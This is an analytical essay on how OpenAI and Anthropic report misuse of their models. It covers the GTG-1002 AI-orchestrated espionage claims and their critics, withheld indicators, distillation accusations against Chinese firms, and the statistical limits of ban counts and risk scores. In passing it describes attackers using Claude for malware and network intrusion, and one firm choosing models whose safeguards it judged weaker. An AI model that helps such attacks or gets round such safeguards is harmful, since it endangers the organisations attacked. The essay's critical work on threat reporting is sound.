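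A single domain name can help researchers trace attackers. In July 2026, hackers used a Claude feature to put a fake download page on Anthropic's website, and infected staff devices at 29 or more organisations. Help Net Security's *How attackers hosted a fake Claude download page on the claude.ai domain* (2026) describes how the security firm Huntress traced the hackers. Registration records for a domain the hackers used led to an email address linked to ten domains, one of which Microsoft had already seized. A leftover file name pointed to a campaign from April. Other researchers can repeat these steps, but nobody could do anything similar with Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

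### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. He said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing security products detected them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) also quotes his suspicion that Anthropic left out indicators so that nobody could challenge its account.

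One of Beaumont's two complaints weakens the other. If existing products already catch these tools, a list of indicators would have added little protection. But it would still have helped outsiders confirm that the attack took place, which seems to me the stronger reason for wanting one.

The Stack quotes djnn, an offensive security specialist who expected a threat report to include domains, file hashes, the attackers' tools and a mapping to standard categories of attack techniques. The Stack noticed that Anthropic mentioned network scanners and password crackers but didn't name any. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. These accusations don't settle whether the report was accurate, because a company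 can advertise itself with a true story.

Other critics doubted that Claude could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why hackers were getting 90% of what they wanted from AI models when everyone else got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, which quotes him, adds that Hexstrike, a publicly available package, already let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needed considerable human expertise. Anthropic reported that the hackers got hallucinations too and that most of their attacks failed, which partly answers Tentler. Murray suggests that the hallucinations may explain the failures.

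The attribution to China was also puzzling. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would expect Chinese state hackers to use a private model, since an American company was likely to catch them. She wondered whether they had wanted Washington to notice. Klein suspected China because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The infrastructure would be much stronger evidence than the working hours, which are easy to fake, but only if someone outside Anthropic could examine it. Klein said there was more that he couldn't reveal.

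BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, but Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said they were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". If he is right, the indicators exist and Beaumont's suspicion looks less likely. CyberScoop doesn't quote him giving a reason for keeping them from everyone else.

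Jen Easterly, who used to run the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said readers still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of failure. A list of server addresses could show that GTG-1002 had attacked someone, but not how much of the work Claude did.

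### Which omissions have a good reason?

Anthropic didn't explain these omissions in the report. The usual reasons for withholding such details are protecting victims' privacy, not disrupting a live investigation, not teaching imitators and keeping detection methods secret. These reasons explain some of the omissions much better than others.

| Missing item | Best reason to withhold it | How well the reason fits |
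|---|---|---|
| Victims' names | Privacy | Well |
| Exact number of successful intrusions | None of the four | Anthropic may have been unsure of the number, but it could have said so |
| Server addresses, domains and file hashes | Live investigation | Well for a while, then less and less |
| Names of the tools | Teaching imitators | Poorly, since the tools were open source |
| Exact prompts | Teaching imitators | Well for prompts that worked, poorly for examples of Claude's mistakes |
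| Evidence of Chinese sponsorship | Live investigation, detection methods | Partly, since Klein gave some of it to a reporter |
| Method behind the 80–90% figure | Detection methods | Poorly |

The indicators are the hardest case. By November, the hackers knew that Anthropic had banned their accounts, but not necessarily which of their servers it had identified. Anthropic also had evidence that the group had handed other teams its access to some victims' systems. Investigators may therefore still have been watching those systems. If so, publishing the servers' addresses could have warned the intruders to move. But the same evidence is a reason to warn other possible victims quickly. An investigation justifies only a delay, and Anthropic could have published the list of addresses once secrecy no longer mattered.

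The percentage would have been the easiest detail to explain. Anthropic could have said in one sentence whether the figure measured hours, requests or tasks, without helping hackers avoid detection or identifying a victim.

Private sharing may protect more people than it seems to, because a large security company that receives a server's address can look for it on all its customers' networks. But an organisation whose suppliers have no agreement with Anthropic gets nothing directly, and the public has to trust that the sharing was useful. A recipient could have announced that the indicators matched an attack it had seen, without publishing them, but none seems to have done so.

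### Has anyone confirmed it since?

No victim seems to have come forward, and no government or security firm seems to have published its own evidence about GTG-1002. This is only weak evidence against the report, because organisations seldom volunteer that spies have broken into their systems, and Anthropic's partners may have promised confidentiality. But The Express Tribune reported analysts' caution that the attribution couldn't be independently verified, and that still seems to be true.

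Some specialists accepted the account anyway. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, treated the campaign as real and saw an advantage in speed and scale for attackers who care less about staying hidden. His reading helps balance those of the more vocal critics, but he reported no separate evidence of the attack.

A second source was possible in principle. The Stack points out that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Volexity studied the attacks from outside and inferred the use of AI from the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could watch the AI at work but had much less information about what happened on the victims' computers. A firm with evidence from the victims could have supplied much of that information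 if it had known which servers to look for.

The broader claim, that state hackers can hand much of their work to AI, has held up better. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, Microsoft said in August 2026 that AI had helped carry out a significant part of an operation by hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic says members of apparently the same group used Claude. Tentler's doubts about what hackers can get from these models now look less convincing, as does the argument that a foreign intelligence service would avoid an American model. But this evidence doesn't establish what GTG-1002 did in September 2025, when the models were much weaker.

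In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic calls the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is softer than its earlier "high confidence". This may just be loose wording, since Anthropic uses the same phrase for other groups, but readers can't tell whether the company has changed its mind.

### The indicators published in September 2026

The cyber section of the September report mentions the 2025 group only briefly and adds no indicators for it. For many of the newer cases, though, Anthropic published the kind of detail that critics had asked for:

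| Case | Traces listed |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Names of its malicious programs for Windows, Android and iOS, with a section of indicators |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Places where they sent stolen data, Telegram group IDs, internet addresses they attacked from |
| Criminals who moved from hotel-booking sites to AI companies | Internet addresses they attacked from |
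| French-speaking hacktivist | Internet addresses, domains and online services |
| Fake news sites run from France | A sample of domains and matching X accounts, with the full list "available separately" |
| Malaysian election operation | Domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Institutions, project codes, codenames and channels that spread the content |

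Anthropic uses the word "indicators" loosely here. A security team can search its records for an internet address, but the codename of an Iranian content factory is mainly useful to researchers who study propaganda. Anthropic lists no indicators for a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates, although it describes the students' course and says where one had been an intern.

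Some of the traces will also go out of date quickly. The Russian group's AI agents kept rewriting its malicious software, and each new version would normally have a new hash. The group also used disposable servers, so blocking their old addresses today may not stop the next attack, though the addresses can still show a victim what happened last spring. A description of the group's methods, such as how it changed the settings of hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests' traffic to its own servers, is likely to help defenders for longer.

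The September lists weaken two possible defences of the 2025 omission. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that publishing attackers' addresses always teaches imitators or reveals its detection methods, and it published indicators for a group it links to Russian intelligence. Anthropic may have had a particular reason to protect the GTG-1002 investigation, or it may have changed its policy after the criticism, but it hasn't said which.

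Anthropic was more open about one omission in its new report, which doesn't identify the scientists in its cases about biological research. The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wasn't claiming the scientists had meant any harm, and that naming them or their labs could put them in danger. Readers can judge that reason for themselves, which they couldn't do with the indicators missing from the 2025 report.

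Specialists also received the new report more warmly. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded it and that security teams can use the indicators. He quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone rewards or requires it. The reception of the two reports suggests that specialists reward disclosure they can use.

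The Russian case also has outside support, which GTG-1002 lacks. Martin reports that Microsoft had linked the hotel Wi-Fi attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. The two companies' accounts may not be fully independent, since Anthropic cites Microsoft's work and shares intelligence with industry partners. Microsoft's findings also don't confirm some of what Anthropic added, such as the theft of WhatsApp conversations from former Ukrainian officials. Readers who distrust Anthropic can still start from Microsoft's account of the same attacks.

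## Do company interests shape which threats are reported?

Cybersecurity firms have published threat reports for much longer than AI developers have, so researchers have had time to study which attacks the firms report. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay asked whether the firms neglect attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and charities, most of whom can't afford to hire them.

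Maschmeyer and his colleagues collected all the public reports they could find on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Of the 700 reports, 629 came from security firms and 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab in Toronto. The firms give these reports away to attract customers for their private reports and protection services. The researchers therefore expected the firms to prefer reporting attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker.

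Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, and 22 made one their main subject. When the firms blamed a state for such an attack, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent reports named those three countries in 6 of 17 cases, and the other states they blamed included Ethiopia, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

The 13% figure alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. The independent centres also study civil society on purpose, and Deibert directs Citizen Lab. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the centres have their own bias and that the counts can't establish why firms left cases out.

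Their evidence about individual hacking groups is stronger. The security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 phishing campaign by APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Another security firm, Trend Micro, listed a "tibetnews" web address among a different group's technical traces, but described the group as interested in government, health care, transport and technology. The address suggested an attack on Tibetans, which Trend Micro didn't discuss. Its analysts may have ignored the clue because Tibetan activists don't buy security products, or may just have missed it.

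### Does this apply to AI developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell threat reports, so the study's explanation doesn't directly apply to them. They also see the attackers who use their models, whoever the victims are, whereas a security firm sees most clearly the attacks on its own customers. For example, OpenAI can catch someone using ChatGPT to insult a Chinese dissident even if the dissident has never used ChatGPT.

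AI developers don't seem to neglect threats to civil society as the security firms did. In June 2026 OpenAI named several Chinese commentators whom the operators had tried to harass, including Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li". Anthropic's September report also covers surveillance and includes a case about Emirati officials, whereas the security firms in the study attributed no threats to the United Arab Emirates.

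Company interests may have shaped the preference for novel attacks and famous attackers. AI developers also have interests that most security firms don't. They want to build data centres, keep ahead of foreign competitors and influence how governments regulate AI. In two of their 2026 reports, the subject closely matched one of these interests.

### OpenAI and the data centres

In its June report, OpenAI described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments. It produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and accounts that were probably fake posted them on X. The second made cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technological dominance.

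OpenAI relies on huge data centres, and many Americans object to them, so evidence that some of the objectors are covert Chinese operators is convenient for the company. OpenAI was fairly careful with this evidence. It called the debate legitimate, noted that the operators had linked to real news stories, and said they were exploiting existing concerns. It put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

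OpenAI still devoted a whole report to the activity, arguing that the posts revealed what Chinese operators were testing. It compared them with earlier campaigns in which fake accounts attacked rare-earth mining companies that competed with China's. That argument is reasonable, but it would also apply to other themes, since the second group asked for comments that spread anti-Jewish tropes, attacked Israel and harassed dissidents. OpenAI called technological competition the group's "most distinctive" theme and put AI in the report's title.

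One part of the report covers attacks on OpenAI rather than misuse of ChatGPT. It describes X accounts that claimed, falsely according to the company, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI connected them to the second group because they reposted that group's material and because accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The connection may well be real, but OpenAI was using a threat report to answer attacks on its own reputation, and it might not have reported a similar smear against a small charity.

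This needn't mean that anyone at OpenAI set out to discredit opponents of data centres, because staff would naturally notice lies about their employer sooner than lies about others.

### Anthropic and the copying accusations

Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, or training models on Claude's answers. The company had made a similar accusation in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. There it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in the Anthropic report of September are much larger:

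| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |
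| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | |

The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for all three months. The periods differ so much that the totals don't reliably show which company was busiest. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high.

The totals also measure how much these companies used Claude, which isn't the same as how much they copied. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude for general AI research, and that Moonshot secretly passed customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period, and it saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges for training. Anthropic doesn't say what share of any company's exchanges ended up as training data. It has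 "high confidence" in its attributions but doesn't explain how it tied the fraudulent accounts to each company.

Anthropic had already used the accusation against Alibaba to ask for legislation. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, the day before a committee hearing. In it, Anthropic asked Congress to close loopholes in restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, penalise the Chinese laboratories responsible, and help American AI companies share information about threats.

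The letter reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. The September report gave a figure of 151 million for a longer period that partly overlaps with the first. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have found more of Alibaba's accounts, but the report doesn't reconcile the two counts.

### How the accused responded

The companies have said very little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't answer a request sent outside business hours. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that in June Alibaba hadn't answered the state-run Global Times.

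The Chinese government was more vocal. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Feng (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that such accusations had no basis in fact or law. Anthropic published its report on 10 September. According to HK01's *Anthropic指中國AI公司蒸餾攻擊 敏感資料也送交 北京反駁報告*, when a reporter asked about it, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she didn't know the specifics and that China opposed attempts to smear the country.

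None of these replies addresses the fraudulent accounts or the rerouted customers. This omission is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that may face American penalties has good legal reasons to keep quiet.

Outside experts have mostly disputed how much distillation matters. Feng quotes An Bo, who heads an AI department at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. An said public evidence didn't support the agencies' claim that distillation was at the core of the companies' work, whether or not they had used American models' answers. He pointed to their efficient designs, which need fewer chips. Even if he is right, Anthropic could also be right that the copying happened. In July, before Anthropic published its detailed figures, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation claims against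 Moonshot's newest model.

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI companies are politically stupid", 2026) argues that Anthropic has put three different wrongs under the label "distillation attack": breaking a contract by training on Claude's answers, opening fake accounts, and secretly forwarding customers' data. The commentator thinks Anthropic is doing this to persuade Congress to outlaw the first, which would otherwise be a commercial dispute.

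The distinction is useful, whatever the aim was. Fake accounts and secret forwarding would be wrong even if everyone agreed that distillation was fair. Training on someone else's work without permission is more contested. Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself for training Claude on song lyrics, which it defends as fair use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made accusations. On 30 September, OpenAI alleged large-scale distillation by Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). But OpenAI also competes with Moonshot, and Music Business Worldwide reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. The US agencies may also have relied partly on what the companies told them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many independent sets of evidence there are.

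### Are the reports marketing?

When a developer reports that criminals used its model for sophisticated work, it also tells customers that the model is capable of such work. Critics made this charge about Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, and they also doubted its technical evidence. A passage in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows why the charge persists. Anthropic writes that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic admits a weakness in its older model here, but it also praises its newer one and criticises a competitor.

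The copying accusations are less obviously good advertising, because they suggest that Claude is worth stealing from but also that competitors can take what makes it valuable. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well a company like Anthropic can defend its lead, an awkward question for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. She also notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, so Anthropic's interest in new rules explains these accusations better than a wish to impress customers does.

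Developers also publish details that probably make them look bad. In one fraud case Anthropic reported, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a biology case, Claude drafted an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and Anthropic's filters didn't block it.

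These admissions are good evidence that the reports are not only advertising, but weaker evidence that they are not meant to support a policy. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support that conclusion, but a company that already held it would also have a reason to publish them.

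Low impact ratings also count in the developers' favour. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from telling readers that hardly anyone had engaged with the data-centre posts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), most of the influence operations Anthropic caught also drew little or no authentic engagement. Readers can use a rating to judge how seriously to take a case, but not to work out why the company picked that case over others.

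The private warnings are harder to dismiss as publicity. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps had evaded their app stores' checks, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It also published web addresses that outsiders could look for.

Forrester concedes of the developers' reports, "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," but argues that security teams should read them anyway, because only the companies that run the models can see this activity and cynical readers will miss useful warnings. It adds that the reports mostly show attackers speeding up old tricks such as phishing, when developers could tell more exciting stories. These are good reasons to read the reports, but they don't settle whether company interests shape which cases are included, since a set of true and useful cases can still be unrepresentative. Forrester also has something to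 gain, since it sells advice to security managers and tells them to use the reports as "ammo" for bigger budgets.

### Who rarely appears?

The Next Web counts six cases in Anthropic's September report of people using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None involved an engineer at an American or European arms company, though at least one such engineer has probably tried. Governments and companies in the United States and allied countries appear as wrongdoers in these reports much less often than Chinese, Russian and Iranian ones. The Emirati case and a network of fake news sites run from France are exceptions.

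Bans on access explain part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow people in China to use their models, so users there have to disguise their location and are breaking a rule whatever they use the models for. In two of its biology cases, Anthropic said it banned accounts used for research on venoms and toxins because they had evaded its regional restrictions. It had designed its filters to allow most of that work, because the same research can lead to new medicines. A scientist in a permitted country could have done similar work without breaking the regional rule.

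Developers also search some places more closely than others. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search that starts with those institutions won't find worrying research at a friendly government's laboratory. Anthropic's systems can also require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be operating from China, Russia or Iran. These checks probably make misuse from those countries easier to catch than the same misuse from Texas.

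Some of the difference is deliberate. In its June report, OpenAI describes its task as disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to use AI for coercion, surveillance and covert interference. An American public relations firm that used ChatGPT to create fake personas of angry citizens would not fit that description well, even if it used the same methods. The difference is surely also partly real, because China, Russia and Iran do run many covert operations.

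Nobody can separate these explanations using the published reports alone. Maschmeyer and his colleagues could compare what security firms wrote about APT28 with what others knew about its victims. A similar test of OpenAI or Anthropic would need a list of cases that the company knew about but chose not to publish, which outsiders don't have. OpenAI clearly had an interest in the data-centre story, and Anthropic in the copying story, but nobody has shown that either company withheld a comparable case that went against its interests. A report from OpenAI exposing a covert campaign in favour of data centres would help separate the explanations.

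## Can published case counts show how much misuse there is?

The number of cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports doesn't reliably show whether misuse is becoming more common, because it also depends on how many people use the model, how well the company looks for misuse and how much it decides to disclose. Readers also can't see which cases the companies left out.

### What goes into a count

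The number of cases a company publishes is roughly the product of five quantities:

published cases = active accounts × share misusing the model × share detected × share investigated × share chosen for publication

Suppose a company has 100 million active accounts and one in a thousand (100,000) is used for misuse. If the company detects 20% of those (20,000), investigates 5% of the ones it detects (1,000), and publishes 1% of the ones it investigates, its threat reports will contain ten cases.

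Suppose a company's threat reports contain 10 cases of misuse one year and 20 the next. People may have become twice as likely to misuse the model. But the count would also double if the company had twice as many users, caught 40% of misuse instead of 20%, hired enough investigators to look into 10% of what it caught instead of 5%, or published 2% of its investigations instead of 1%. The count could even double while misuse fell, if the share of accounts misusing the model halved and the share of misuse detected rose from 20% to 80%.

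The formula leaves out innocent accounts that the company flags by mistake, and it treats each account as a separate case. OpenAI's running total of over 40 is a count of networks, each of which may have a handful of accounts or hundreds. The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what misuse is. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI said that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls in a grey zone, where someone who asks for a translation or a change to some code may or may not intend harm. A company that defines misuse differently will get a different count from the same users.

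### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, many more than a threat report can describe one by one. Anthropic investigated and banned other accounts for such activity in the same period, but the researchers chose these because they had enough detail to match what each user did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

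They summarized each account's activity and picked out the techniques each summary described. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, the catalogue's broader categories. Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. For example, 560 of the 832 had Claude help them develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

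The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the attack's actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Under such a formula, an account whose user had built working malware would score zero if Anthropic knew of no victim, even though defenders would want to know about it. Adding the parts avoids this problem. The score measures how worrying an account is, which isn't the same as how likely its attack was to succeed.

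The average risk score was 46.8, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. Neither a user's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used predicted the score well. GTG-1002, the group in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts used.

The share of the study's accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise of almost 23 percentage points. If each half contained roughly 416 accounts, random variation would seldom produce a gap of more than about seven points.

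Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but point out that more users, including some with low or middling skills, asked for help with work inside a victim's network. Requests to discover accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data by 6.2%. The development of malware and other attack tools fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%.

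These changes fit the researchers' explanation, but they are fairly small and aren't independent evidence for it. If Anthropic had become better at spotting users who were already inside a victim's network, it would have caught more of them, and their techniques would appear more often in the data. The study would then show the same shift even if attackers as a whole had changed nothing.

The researchers also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations "is growing", but their text doesn't give the number of accounts in each half of the year. Even if it did, an increase wouldn't show that there were more attackers, because the sample was chosen for its detail.

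### How selection could produce the same rise

An invented example shows how much selection could change the published figures even if the attackers stayed the same. Suppose that in each half of the year there were 10,000 malicious cyber accounts on Claude, and 20% of them were medium risk or higher.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts that enter the study | 4% of 2,000 = 80 | 10.2% of 2,000 = 204 |
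| Less risky accounts that enter the study | 2% of 8,000 = 160 | 2% of 8,000 = 160 |
| Riskier accounts as a share of the study | 33% | 56% |

A riskier account is 2.0 times as likely as a less risky one to enter the study in the first half, and 5.1 times as likely in the second half. That change alone reproduces Anthropic's result.

This example is hypothetical, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true share of risky accounts or how likely each kind was to enter the study. A change from 2.0 to 5.1 would be large, so a mixture of causes is more plausible. If the true share rose from 20% to 30%, riskier accounts would only have to go from 2.0 to about 3.0 times as likely to enter. If selection didn't change at all, the true share would have risen from 20% to 39%. The published percentages fit all of these cases equally well.

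At least some effect of this kind seems likely. Someone who breaks into a network with Claude's help probably leaves a more detailed record than someone who asks for one malicious script, and the researchers needed detail. Investigators also presumably spend more time on the accounts that look worst.

The problem will probably get worse. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is using the study's results to improve its detection of techniques associated with high risk scores. Anthropic should do this, but a repeat of the study would then probably find more high-risk accounts even if attackers did nothing new. Anthropic could partly correct for this by counting only the accounts that its older detectors would also have caught. It could also score a random sample of all the accounts it bans for cyber misuse, including those with little detail.

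### What Anthropic's ban totals include

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans for any reason, and it reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
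| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Dividing the 832 accounts in the cyber study by the 11.4 million banned accounts gives 0.007%, which is not a reliable estimate of how much misuse is serious. The 832 are only the cyber cases with enough detail for the study, and the two counts overlap only in the first few months of 2026. The 11.4 million also includes bans for many kinds of rule-breaking unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations, terms of service breaches, and opening an account from a country where Claude isn't available. The total would therefore count a student banned for living in an unsupported country the same as a ransomware gang.

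Even a complete count of misuse bans, divided by all bans, would only show what share of bans were for misuse. To estimate what share of users Anthropic bans for misuse, readers would also need the number of active accounts, which wasn't among the figures Anthropic published when it launched its Transparency Hub, the website where the ban totals appear.

The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people are involved, because one person or group can run many accounts. In its February 2026 post on distillation, Anthropic described services that secretly resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, a new one replaced it. Faster enforcement can therefore raise the number of bans even if the number of people behind the network stays the same. If Anthropic takes a month to find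 each account, a network that needs 20,000 accounts will lose about 20,000 a month, and if it takes a week, the network will lose about 20,000 a week.

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose almost eightfold between the last two half-years, from 1.45 million to 11.4 million. A change in what it counts seems an unlikely reason, because the two latest editions give the same grounds for a ban. In February 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave only violations of its usage policy as grounds, and it did the same that August. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The company may have started to count more kinds of ban then, or it may just have described them more fully. The later jump probably has another cause, such as more users, more fraudulent accounts or stricter enforcement.

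The 10.6% reversal rate applies only to users who appealed, and there was roughly one appeal for every 29 bans. If 10.6% of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true figure is probably lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and a fraud network can open another account instead. It may still be well above the 42,000 bans reversed on appeal, since some innocent users won't bother to appeal or won't know how. The rise in the reversal rate from 3.3% to 10.6% suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, unless it became more lenient with appeals.

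### Do OpenAI and Google publish equivalent totals?

OpenAI doesn't seem to publish a worldwide total of banned accounts, and its October 2026 threat report also left out account numbers, as CNA noted. OpenAI has given a weekly figure for attempted distillation, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, but this covers only one kind of misuse. Its EU transparency report for 2024 covers accounts the company terminated for content-related violations of law or policy. Anthropic also publishes an EU report, but says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within its scope.

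OpenAI publishes a worldwide total for one serious kind of abuse, counting the reports of child sexual abuse material it sends to the US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026.

Earlier figures show how much the choice of unit matters. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, Briefly's summary of an Ars Technica article, gives 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. But the number of pieces of content in those reports rose only about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. OpenAI had apparently switched from putting several items in one report to filing about one report per item. OpenAI also warns in its report for early 2025 that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content.

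Anthropic's reports to NCMEC also rose, partly because it added a new way of finding the material. In the first half of 2025, it sent NCMEC 613 pieces of content and described only one detection method, which compared the hashes of users' uploads with those of known images. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports. Of these, 2,018 came from software that recognises previously unrecorded images and 12,614 came from hash matching, so the new software explains only a small part of the increase. Growth in users, a rise in abuse or wider use of hash matching could explain the rest.

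Google also publishes figures for its reports to NCMEC, but according to Briefly it doesn't specify what share relates to AI. Readers therefore can't use Google's total to compare Gemini with ChatGPT or Claude.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Companies can publish rates when they decide to. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress:

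| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 150,000 of every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because this figure is a share of users, readers can account for growth. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays the same, they can see that the number of users in crisis rose only because more people use ChatGPT.

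OpenAI discloses most of the limits of these estimates. Some users show more than one sign, so adding the three rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI expects its definitions and methods to change, so later figures may not be comparable. The shares also cover a single week, and the share over a whole year would be higher because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

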